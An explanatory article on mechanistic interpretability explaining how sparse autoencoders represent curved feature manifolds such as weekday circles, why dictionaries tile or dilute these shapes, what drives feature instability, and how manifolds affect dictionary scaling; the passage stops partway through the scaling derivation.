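# When sparse dictionaries miss computation carried by the geometry between features

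## What a sparse dictionary describes and what it leaves undescribed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Since 2023, one of its main tools has been the sparse dictionary, a long list of directions chosen so that any internal state of the network is roughly a sum of a few of them. Researchers label each direction, for example "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", and read a state as a handful of labels. But several well-studied networks represent dates, counts and other quantities as positions on circles and curves, and compute by moving along them. For such a network, a list of labels can be correct in every entry and still leave out how the network gets its answer.

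### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, which is a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and the space of all such vectors is called activation space.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, keep a running vector for each token called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any point it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back. One could therefore rotate the whole space, rotate every layer's weights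 to match, and get a network with identical behaviour. The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, so researchers have to look for meaningful directions some other way.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of part of the information in their residual streams, and writes the result into the current token's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel, each in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

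Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function and adds its output back to the stream. Many neurons respond to an odd mixture of inputs, so they are less natural units of study than they seem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

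### Features as directions

If neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the obvious replacement. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that each concept is a direction in activation space, and that the concept's strength is the length along that direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as the sum of each present feature's direction multiplied by its strength. The features may be complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

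A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, since activity in one feature looks like slight activity in many others. The interference stays low if few features are active at once, and non-linear functions can filter out small amounts of it. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect, which had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, in directions that were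 not all perpendicular.

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, later wrote in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this hypothesis had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they add together and that a longer vector represents a more intense version of the same feature. Olah thinks the second claim is much more fundamental. Without it, he writes, the field would have to start over, whereas most methods could adapt to multidimensional features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) accept that a network's state is a sparse sum and dispute only that every term in it is one-dimensional.

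### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that researchers train on a large stock of activations from a finished model. The equations below follow Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with lighter notation. The encoder turns an activation **x** into F strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

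The vector **e**ᵢ holds learned weights, and its dot product with **x** measures how well the activation matches them. The number bᵢ is a learned offset, which works as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so the feature stays off unless the match is good enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

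Here **d**ᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes and **b** is a constant vector. A dictionary feature is one such direction together with the encoder's rule for when it is active. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\Big]$$

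The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty, so training favours solutions that use few features at a time. Multiplying each strength by the length of **d**ᵢ prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its directions. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over the activations in the training set.

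When a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features can reconstruct the same activation, and only the sparsity requirement narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak algorithm to find the features because they feared a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The training loss rewards both sparsity and accurate reconstruction, but it has no term for how the directions **d**ᵢ lie relative to one another or for what later layers do with the activation. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025)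 argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each encoder design is also biased towards the concepts that fit its built-in assumptions.

Two relatives of the SAE, the transcoder and the crosscoder, come up often. A transcoder imitates a computation instead of a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) uses one to replace an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which reads and rebuilds several layers at once with one shared set of features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a hybrid, the cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input of one MLP layer and predicts contributions to the outputs of all the MLP layers downstream.

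### Feature manifolds

Some quantities sit awkwardly on a line. Weekdays repeat, and colours vary in hue and lightness together. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations on which position encodes the value of a variable. The simplest one for weekdays is a circle, with day k (Monday is 0, Sunday is 6) at

$$\cos(2\pi k/7)\,\mathbf{u} + \sin(2\pi k/7)\,\mathbf{v}$$

where **u** and **v** are perpendicular directions in activation space.

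Two numbers describe the size of such a shape. Its intrinsic dimension is how many coordinates it takes to locate a point on the shape. The dimension of the surrounding subspace is how many straight directions it takes to contain the shape. A curve has intrinsic dimension one, because a single number, such as the angle on a circle, locates any point on it. A circle needs a subspace of two dimensions, a helix needs three, and a curve that keeps bending in new directions may need many more. Olah suspects that networks bend some shapes through many dimensions like this, because neighbouring points on a simple curve are nearly parallel and later layers may need to tell them apart. If he is right, a curve that looks like a simple circle in a two-dimensional plot could have bends in other dimensions that matter to later layers.

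Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. When every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They offer the model as a case where exact reasoning is possible and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. They also admit that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope.

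Engels and colleagues revise superposition similarly. Each term in their sum is a low-dimensional vector inside its own subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. They require features to be irreducible so that two unrelated features don't count as one two-dimensional feature. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle meets this condition because knowing a point's cosine leaves only two possible values for its sine. Olah suggests that if the network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the points also has meaning, which is a further sign that the points for the seven days belong to one continuous shape.

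### What a probe shows and what an intervention shows

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is present and easy to extract, but the network may not use it. Engels and colleagues cite a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in one language model. The researchers who found it judged that it played no causal role.

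In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs and observe how the output changes. This is usually called steering when the aim is to push behaviour in a chosen direction. If moving an activation along the supposed shape changes the output as expected from that shape, later layers depend on that part of the activation. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for one weekday to the average for the next and saw the probabilities of the output words change smoothly.

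Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, ran both kinds of test on a small network that had learned to give the compass direction from one American city to another. A linear probe fitted on some of the cities recovered the map coordinates of the held-out ones almost perfectly (an R² of 0.98). When they removed more than 90% of the network's dimensions and kept only the coordinate subspace, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinate subspace and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 22%. The probe result alone could not have shown whether the network used the coordinates it stored.

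Interventions can also mislead if they push the activation into a state that doesn't occur when the network runs normally. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, a network learned to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car rolls about in a valley. The car's position lay along a curve in activation space. Steering along that curve moved the predicted car smoothly over the hillside. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled pictures, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated spot. A researcher who had tried only the straight line might have concluded that the network had no usable representation of the car's position.

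### Why the placement of the vectors matters

Jake Mendel argued in June 2024, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that even an SAE with no practical faults, with perfect reconstruction and an exact label for every feature, would not explain the activation space. His test of an explanation is whether a listener could use it to build a functionally equivalent space, when the speaker may use only concepts they understand. The superposition explanation is roughly that there are 100 million features, each with a short description, and that every activation is a linear combination of the relevant ones. For the feature directions, "any nearly orthogonal overcomplete basis will do". A listener who followed these instructions would build a space where the right features were active on the right texts, but it would be much less useful to the network.

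Mendel does not allow the speaker to hand over the decoder matrix, which lists every direction. The matrix reproduces the space, but so would the network's own weights, and nobody regards the weights as an explanation.

His main example is the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The days appear in order, and superposition gives no reason to expect that. He adds that two-dimensional maps of feature vectors show related features grouped together, which random placement would not produce. He also suspects a streetlight effect, in which researchers spotted circles because they are flat, easy to plot and familiar from earlier work on arithmetic, and he concludes that less visible arrangements are probably everywhere. That conclusion is a guess, and two circles were thin evidence for it.

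If the seven weekdays lie in order at equal distances around a circle, the same rotation adds two days to any of them. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so a rotation of about 103 degrees takes Monday to Wednesday, Thursday to Saturday and Sunday to Tuesday. This rotation is a linear map, which a network could store in its weights as four numbers.

If Tuesday and Wednesday trade places and the other five days stay put, Thursday must still go to Saturday and Friday to Sunday, each two places on. A linear map of the plane is fixed by what it does to two vectors in different directions, so Thursday and Friday already force the map to be the 103-degree rotation. But that rotation takes Monday to Tuesday's new place instead of Wednesday's, so no linear map gets all seven days right. A linear map works for only 42 of the 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven places (one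 in 120), those in which every day sits the same number of places on from the day before.

An SAE with one feature per weekday would have the same labels, firing patterns and reconstruction error for both circles. The "Tuesday" feature, for example, is active only on Tuesday and at the same strength in both. The only difference is that two columns of the decoder are swapped.

The example depends on fitting seven days into two dimensions. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the representation would take seven dimensions, but a linear map could carry out any reshuffling of the days, so their arrangement would not matter. Scrambling the days on the circle removes the one short rule that covers every case, but the sum is still possible because MLP neurons could pick out each day and look up its answer separately.

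Mendel considered a more careful version of the superposition account, in which the speaker also supplies the correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues show that this version can explain more than he allowed. In their text data, January appears near February and December more often than near August, and so on around the year. They trained a small autoencoder to compress the 10,000 most frequent words, and it arranged the months in a ring. Interference is useful here instead of harmful, because when "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the reconstruction of "Christmas", usually correctly. A ring of months could thus follow from word statistics alone, without any calendar arithmetic. The same paper also describes circles that correlations cannot explain. Networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like a clock, put numbers on circles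 because the computation needs the sine and cosine as values, although no pair of numbers is correlated in the data. Prieto and colleagues leave to future work the question of which account fits a given ring in a large language model.

Mendel also questions what good SAE results prove. If sentences were arranged in a space where distance measured difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. A clustering program would find clusters accurately labelled "blue" and "boat", but they would be a by-product of arranging the sentences by meaning. If training an SAE resembles clustering, it could find clean, well-labelled features in almost any sensibly organised space, whether or not the network computes with those features. Mendel concedes that this argument weakens as SAEs improve, because near-perfect reconstruction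 from a few well-described features would rule out more of the rival theories.

Mendel saw three options for a better theory. There may be no general theory to find, only a separate explanation for each structure, such as a circle or a tetrahedron. Superposition may survive with an added theory of where the vectors go. One early candidate is a tree that links broad features to the narrower ones they split into in larger dictionaries, though it is hard to see how a tree would produce a circle. Or a new theory may replace superposition and predict the success of SAEs as a side effect, which Mendel thought more likely than an addition. Prieto and colleagues' explanation of the months is an addition to superposition, and it covers at least one of the cases that troubled him.

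### Three senses of "miss"

Critics who say that dictionaries miss geometry can mean quite different things.

A sparse dictionary may not reconstruct **x** fully, and none of its features describe the part it misses. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, that part could be as much as 35% of the variance. Rare concepts are one suspected cause. Olah pointed out that a dictionary with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about individual street intersections. He estimated the shortfall at a factor of 100 or more.

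A sparse dictionary may also keep a structure but split it across features. Bhalla and colleagues observe that an SAE which reconstructs well must preserve the geometry somewhere in its feature strengths. But each feature typically covers one stretch of the shape (tiling), and its label describes only that stretch. Sometimes the labels still make the shape easy to guess. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a temperature curve with a feature for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other, and most readers would guess that a scale connects them. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a harder case, a shape on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 SAE features that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Port", terms for statistical correlation, and words about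 absorption, and none of the labels mentions rhyme. The example shows that labels can hide a shape this thoroughly, but it is little evidence of how often they do, because Goodfire is developing its own tools for finding manifolds and chose the example to make a point.

Finally, the network may perform an operation that no feature describes. The seven weekday features lose no information about the circle, and a careful reader could notice that they form a set. But they don't show that the network adds two days by rotating the circle, because the rotation relates positions before a layer to positions after it. A transcoder does model that step, but it could reproduce it as seven separate, correct rules, such as Monday to Wednesday and Tuesday to Thursday. A low reconstruction error is good evidence against lost information, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary has split the shape into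 pieces. Finding the operation requires intervening on the shape as a whole.

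## How a dictionary breaks up a curved shape

The number of features that can be active at once largely determines how finely a sparse dictionary divides a curve among its features. A circle is a simple example that shows why.

### The circle by hand

If a circle of radius 1 is centred on the decoder's constant vector **b** and each point can have only one active feature, the decoder can reach only points on rays from the centre, one ray per feature. This is because a feature's strength sets the distance along its ray, not its direction. For a point on the circle at angle α from the nearest ray, the best strength is cos α, which leaves an error of sin α.

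N features fit the circle best when they are spaced at equal angles. The error is largest halfway between two neighbouring rays, at an angle of π/N from each, where it equals sin(π/N). Keeping the error to 0.1 takes 32 features, since sin(π/31) is 0.101 and sin(π/32) is 0.098. Each feature then covers an arc of about 11 degrees. Halving the allowed error roughly doubles the number of features needed.

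With two active features per point, three features can rebuild the circle with no error. If they point 120 degrees apart, every point on the circle lies on or between two of them and is a weighted sum of those two, with no negative weights. For example, the point midway between two features is their sum.

A real SAE needs a fourth feature because its encoder computes each strength from a single weighted sum, and in the three-feature arrangement the right formula for a feature's strength is different on each side of the feature. Four features work if they form opposite pairs, **u** and −**u**, **v** and −**v**. At angle θ their strengths are the positive parts of cos θ, −cos θ, sin θ and −sin θ. A ReLU encoder computes these exactly, and at most two are active at any point.

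So with two features active at once, four coordinates can replace 32 local detectors. A third active feature does not improve accuracy, because no error remains, but many SAEs do not penalize it either. These TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero instead of penalizing activity. If k is large enough, they can spread the circle over extra features without increasing the loss, and training does not favor one way of spreading it over another.

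In a language model, the budget of active features covers the whole activation, which carries many concepts at once. The dictionary might therefore use one feature for a circle when the token's activation carries many other concepts, and five for the same circle when it carries few.

### What it takes to capture a shape

Bhalla and colleagues give a definition that separates these outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold to precision ε if there is one fixed, small group S of features for which

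$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } \mathbf{x} \text{ on the manifold.}$$

"Small" means about as many features as the surrounding subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle. The four-feature circle uses slightly more because ReLU strengths cannot be negative, but it still fits the idea. The 32-feature circle rebuilds every point to within 0.1, but it does not meet the definition because different points need different features, so no small group can rebuild the whole circle.

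When the definition holds, the SAE is in the compact capture regime, and the group's strengths act as coordinates on the shape. In shattering, each feature is active on its own patch and nearly silent elsewhere, so moving along the shape switches one feature off and the next one on. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells, neurons in an animal's hippocampus that each fire in one part of a room. In dilution, several features are active at each point, and the sets for neighbouring points overlap heavily. The total number of features is far larger than the number of dimensions, often by a factor of ten. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the worst case for interpretation because the features neither divide the shape cleanly nor serve as coordinates.

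Their recovery theorem gives conditions that guarantee capture. The manifold must lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary must contain k features that span exactly that subspace. No two features in the dictionary may be too close to parallel, meaning the absolute cosine between them must stay below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold well, the k features alone rebuild it with an error of the same order. This holds because the dictionary's features point in such different directions that those outside the group cannot cancel one another, so any sizeable activity among them would show up as reconstruction error.

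For a circle, the limit on the cosine between features is 1/3, so every pair must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For a shape in six dimensions, the minimum angle is about 85 degrees. Neighbours in the 32-feature circle are only 11 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.98. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a dictionary that has tiled the shape, and it gives no reason to think that training will avoid tiling. It also assumes an ideal encoder that picks features one at a time and readjusts their strengths after each choice, whereas an SAE computes all the strengths in one step. The theorem does show that a dictionary of straight directions can hold a curved shape compactly.

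### Why training adds features

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise the circle calculation to more dimensions. Suppose a concept varies within a subspace of d dimensions at distance t from the origin, and the SAE may use only k features for it, with k smaller than d. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the dictionary needs at least

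$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

features, where C does not depend on ε.

Any k features span a flat slice of k dimensions, and the points within ε of that slice form a thin slab. Each slab covers a share of the possible values proportional to (ε/t) raised to the power d − k. N features form at most Nᵏ groups of k, so at most Nᵏ slabs must cover all the possible values, and rearranging gives the bound.

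For a concept in eight dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 128 with one active feature, by 8 with two, and by 2 with four. With eight active features, a basis of eight features eliminates the error. Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative strengths, so each feature covers two opposite arcs of a circle, and the first case above would take 16 features instead of 32.

The number of tiles a dictionary needs grows exponentially with the dimension only for concepts that vary in all d dimensions. The proof requires the concept's values to fill some patch of a sphere in the subspace, as a circle does in a plane and the surface of a ball does in three dimensions. A curve winding through six dimensions doesn't fill such a patch, and the number of tiles it needs grows with its length rather than exponentially with the dimension. Many of the best-studied shapes in language models are curves,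 so exponential growth is less of a problem for them than one might expect from the theorem.

The bound concerns what a dictionary needs, but Dalili and Mahdavi also ask what training favours. For this, they study the activity penalty from the loss in the previous section, usually called an ℓ1 penalty. Suppose the dictionary already has perpendicular features **u** and **v** for a circle, and strengths may be negative. The point at 45 degrees needs a strength of 0.71 from each, a total of 1.41. A new feature aimed at that point would need a strength of only 1, so it lowers the penalty even though **u** and **v** can already represent every point on the circle.

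The full proof accounts for how the penalty also weakens reconstruction. In its version of the loss, the penalty shrinks each active strength by λ, leaving an error of λ along **u** and another along **v**. The diagonal direction lines up with both errors, and its match with the combined error is λ√2. Using it adds a penalty of only λ per unit of strength, so a small amount of it lowers the total loss. The same holds for every direction in the subspace other than the basis directions. The theorem on capture requires a clean basis with nothing nearly parallel to it, but under an ℓ1 penalty, adding features that break this condition lowers the loss.

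*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) examines the same pressure when the dictionary can be any size. With an ℓ1 penalty, one optimal solution gives every ray of data from the constant vector its own feature. Each point on a circle lies on its own ray, so features can keep splitting as long as the dictionary grows.

These ℓ1 results do not carry over to TopK SAEs, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge, because TopK does not penalize activation strength. They tested TopK separately on synthetic activations with known subspaces and counted how many features accounted for 90% of each concept's reconstruction. When the SAE could use 64 features at a time, 16-dimensional concepts took about 32 features, two per dimension, as in the four-feature circle. Lowering the limit to 32 broke up these largest concepts first. Their count rose to 647, while four-dimensional concepts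 stayed near 8 features throughout.

Features can also split when there is no curved shape. Dorrell shows that an ℓ1 dictionary cannot stably hold a "dog" feature alongside a "labrador" feature that is active only when "dog" is. Training either replaces "dog" with separate breed features or leaves it active only on dogs whose breed has no feature of its own. So a broad feature splitting into narrow ones is not, by itself, evidence that the concept is a manifold.

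### From synthetic shapes to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested the three regimes on synthetic data, where they knew which shapes were present. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space, and scaled them to equal size. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and k between 3 and 25 on two million of these sums.

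The capture score measured how much of each shape could be rebuilt from the features that best matched it, using as many features as the shape has dimensions. The score peaked near k = 4 and fell on both sides. At lower k, the SAE used the same features for unrelated shapes and shattered each shape across those features. At higher k, many redundant features fired at every point (dilution).

The peak at four active features is puzzling. The shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so spanning four of them should take ten or eleven features. Groups of features that tend to fire together matched the true shapes most cleanly at k between about 8 and 16, which fits that estimate better. The benchmark is evidence that capture works best in a middle range of k, but it doesn't provide a rule for finding that range. It is also an easy test, because the 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total and would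 almost fit in the space without sharing any. Researchers suspect much more crowding in language models.

The researchers then turned to layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens:

- a standard SAE with an ℓ1 penalty;
- TopK;
- BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of tokens so that some tokens can use more features than others;
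- JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature;
- Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and most had 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. The test shapes came from prompts in which one quantity varied, such as a temperature, an age, a colour code, a weekday or a year.

None of the five types achieved compact capture. As the researchers allowed more features per shape, the share of variance explained kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the shape's number of dimensions, then levelled off. Adding features one at a time built up the curve from short, nearly straight pieces. The researchers concluded that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Unlike in the benchmark, a shape's exact contribution to a Llama activation is unknown, so some of the extra features may describe other things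 that vary between the prompts.

Bhalla and colleagues plotted each feature's strength along the line of years as a tuning curve, which neuroscientists use to show how strongly a neuron responds to each value of a quantity. The features overlapped, with some responding to particular decades and others rising and falling every ten years with the last digit. Identifying a year therefore takes both a decade feature and a last-digit feature. The last-digit features may reflect spelling as much as time, because Llama 3's tokenizer splits "1987" into "198" and "7", and the researchers read the activations at the final token.

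Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar spread in another model, Mistral 7B. They identified 77 SAE features that respond to the names of months, which form a ring of only twelve points. The twelve features that contributed most to the ring accounted for 28% of the group's activity on those words.

The slant-rhyme shape from the previous section shows how such a spread looks to someone reading labels. Of the 23 labels that Goodfire lists, 17 name a word or fragment containing the letters "or", including "Horn", "morph", "Corporate" and "Norwegian". The shape arranges words by the sound at the end, but a reader who saw all 23 labels together would probably suspect a spelling pattern, often at the start of a word. The other six labels, which include closing HTML tags, the sides of triangles and human evolution, would not help the reader find the pattern. A reader inspecting one feature at a time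 would have no reason to group the 23 together.

Goodfire places dilution between shattering and compact capture, based on how much neighbouring points share their features. In the synthetic benchmark, dilution appears beyond capture, at the highest k, because the budget is too large. If too large a budget also causes dilution in Llama, making its SAEs sparser should bring them closer to capture, at least until shattering begins. The published Llama curve averages over all the SAEs, so it does not test this.

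### What each type of SAE assumes

The type of encoder affects where the cuts fall. Hindupur and colleagues describe encoders' built-in assumptions about the region of activation space where a concept is present. A ReLU feature depends on one weighted sum, so its region has a single flat boundary. This suits concepts that a flat cut can separate from everything else.

A TopK feature is active where its score is among the k highest. Without offsets, doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the region where a feature is active is a wedge that widens from the origin. This shape suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also gives every activation the same number of features, however many dimensions its concepts need. If the data mixes simple and complex concepts, any fixed k will be too small for some and too large for others, which would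 produce shattering and dilution in the same dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues saw the effect of SAEs' assumptions in the space around Llama's weekday circle. They sampled points in that space and coloured each point by its most active feature. Both TopK and ℓ1 SAEs had features for individual days, but TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while ℓ1 SAEs divided it along straight boundaries.

Hindupur and colleagues proposed SpaDE, which compares an activation with a set of learned points instead of directions. Points suit curved regions, but they handle mixtures badly. If an activation is the sum of a position on the weekday circle and a position on the temperature curve, a learned point has to represent a combination, such as a cold Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such points cannot lie close to either shape separately. In their Llama tests, SpaDE explained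 about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% or more for the five main types.

### Do curved shapes explain unstable features?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different features, which is a problem for the view that features are the network's real components. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that geometry may be responsible. If many sets of features can tile a shape equally well, the one a run finds depends on chance. They compared SAEs of different types on Llama and found that the feature directions matched only weakly, but on points from one shape, the SAEs' feature strengths gave closely matching coordinates.

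Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the instability by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Slightly more than half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer.

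The unstable features changed from run to run but spanned a similar subspace. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for its own. The researchers reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

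This agrees with the geometric explanation, but two details count against curved shapes as the main cause. The recurring subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while a weekday circle takes up only two. The unstable features also tend to respond to fragments of spelling rather than to quantities such as dates or colours. Automatic labels mention substrings for 39% of the unstable features, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

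The matching rule requires a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45.6 degrees between two features. If two runs each cover a circle with four or more evenly spaced features, then every feature in one run has a counterpart within 45 degrees in the other, however the two sets are rotated. The test would therefore count an evenly tiled circle as perfectly stable, so rotation alone cannot explain unmatched features. Only uneven coverings, features that mix in other directions, or shapes of higher dimension could fail the test.

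The training objective affects how many features are unstable, so geometry alone doesn't explain the instability. SAEs trained on the same activations with an ℓ1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3% to 0.6%), but they reconstructed less accurately than TopK SAEs. Among the TopK SAEs, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%. This increase would be expected if features are unstable because allowing more active features gives the SAE more freedom in which features it learns, a freedom that exists for flat subspaces as well as curved shapes.

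An SAE can break up a structure even when it has no curvature. Delisle and Tan (2026) describe such a case in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Many language models produce a few enormous values on certain tokens, so a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. A TopK SAE could reconstruct that direction, which is a straight line, with one feature. Instead, it typically uses 38 to 106 features that point partly along the line and cancel one another in other directions, and the set of features differs from run to run.

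These features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, but they dominate rankings of importance, which researchers measure by switching off a feature and recording how much the model's predictions worsen. In five models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features reappeared in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose to between 73% and 99.5%. This is strong evidence that the dominant direction caused the instability in the top 50, because removing it eliminated most of that instability. But the share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the most important features and little of the rest.

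Limited training data is another possible explanation. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction was near the reference level much earlier, so an SAE can reconstruct well long before its features settle. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the random seed, so it does not measure how much two fully trained SAEs would still differ.

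Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. More data therefore removes some of the instability, but apparently not all of it. Curved shapes may account for some of the remaining 8%. Delisle and Tan removed their straight line from the activations and checked whether the unstable features disappeared with it, but nobody has yet done the same with a known curved manifold.

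## What curved shapes cost in dictionary size and leftover error

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, so every feature it uses for a curved shape is unavailable for other concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how serious this problem could become by adapting Ari Brill's general model of neural network scaling.

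### Dividing a budget of features

Suppose concept i is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations, and the dictionary gives it nᵢ of its N features. Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. The losses on different concepts then add up, and training comes down to choosing the nᵢ that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

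where Lᵢ(n) is the loss on concept i, including the activity penalty, when it has n features.

A concept that is simply present or absent needs one feature, and a second would not reduce the loss. If every concept were like this, N features would cover the N most frequent concepts, and a larger dictionary would always cover rarer ones. But when a concept lies on a manifold, the loss may keep falling as features are added. Extra features can then lower the loss either by tiling a common manifold more finely or by representing a rare concept.

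Two exponents determine whether a dictionary reduces loss more by representing another concept or by adding features to a manifold. The first, α, describes how quickly concepts become rare: the i-th most frequent concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). The second, β, describes how quickly the loss on a manifold falls as features are added, with n features leaving a loss proportional to n^−β. The first few features remove nearly all of the loss when β is large, but the loss falls slowly when β is small, so later features continue to help.

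At the best allocation, one more feature must save the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a feature would lower the loss. If every concept is a manifold with the same β, an extra feature on concept i saves about pᵢβnᵢ^−(1+β). Setting these savings equal gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

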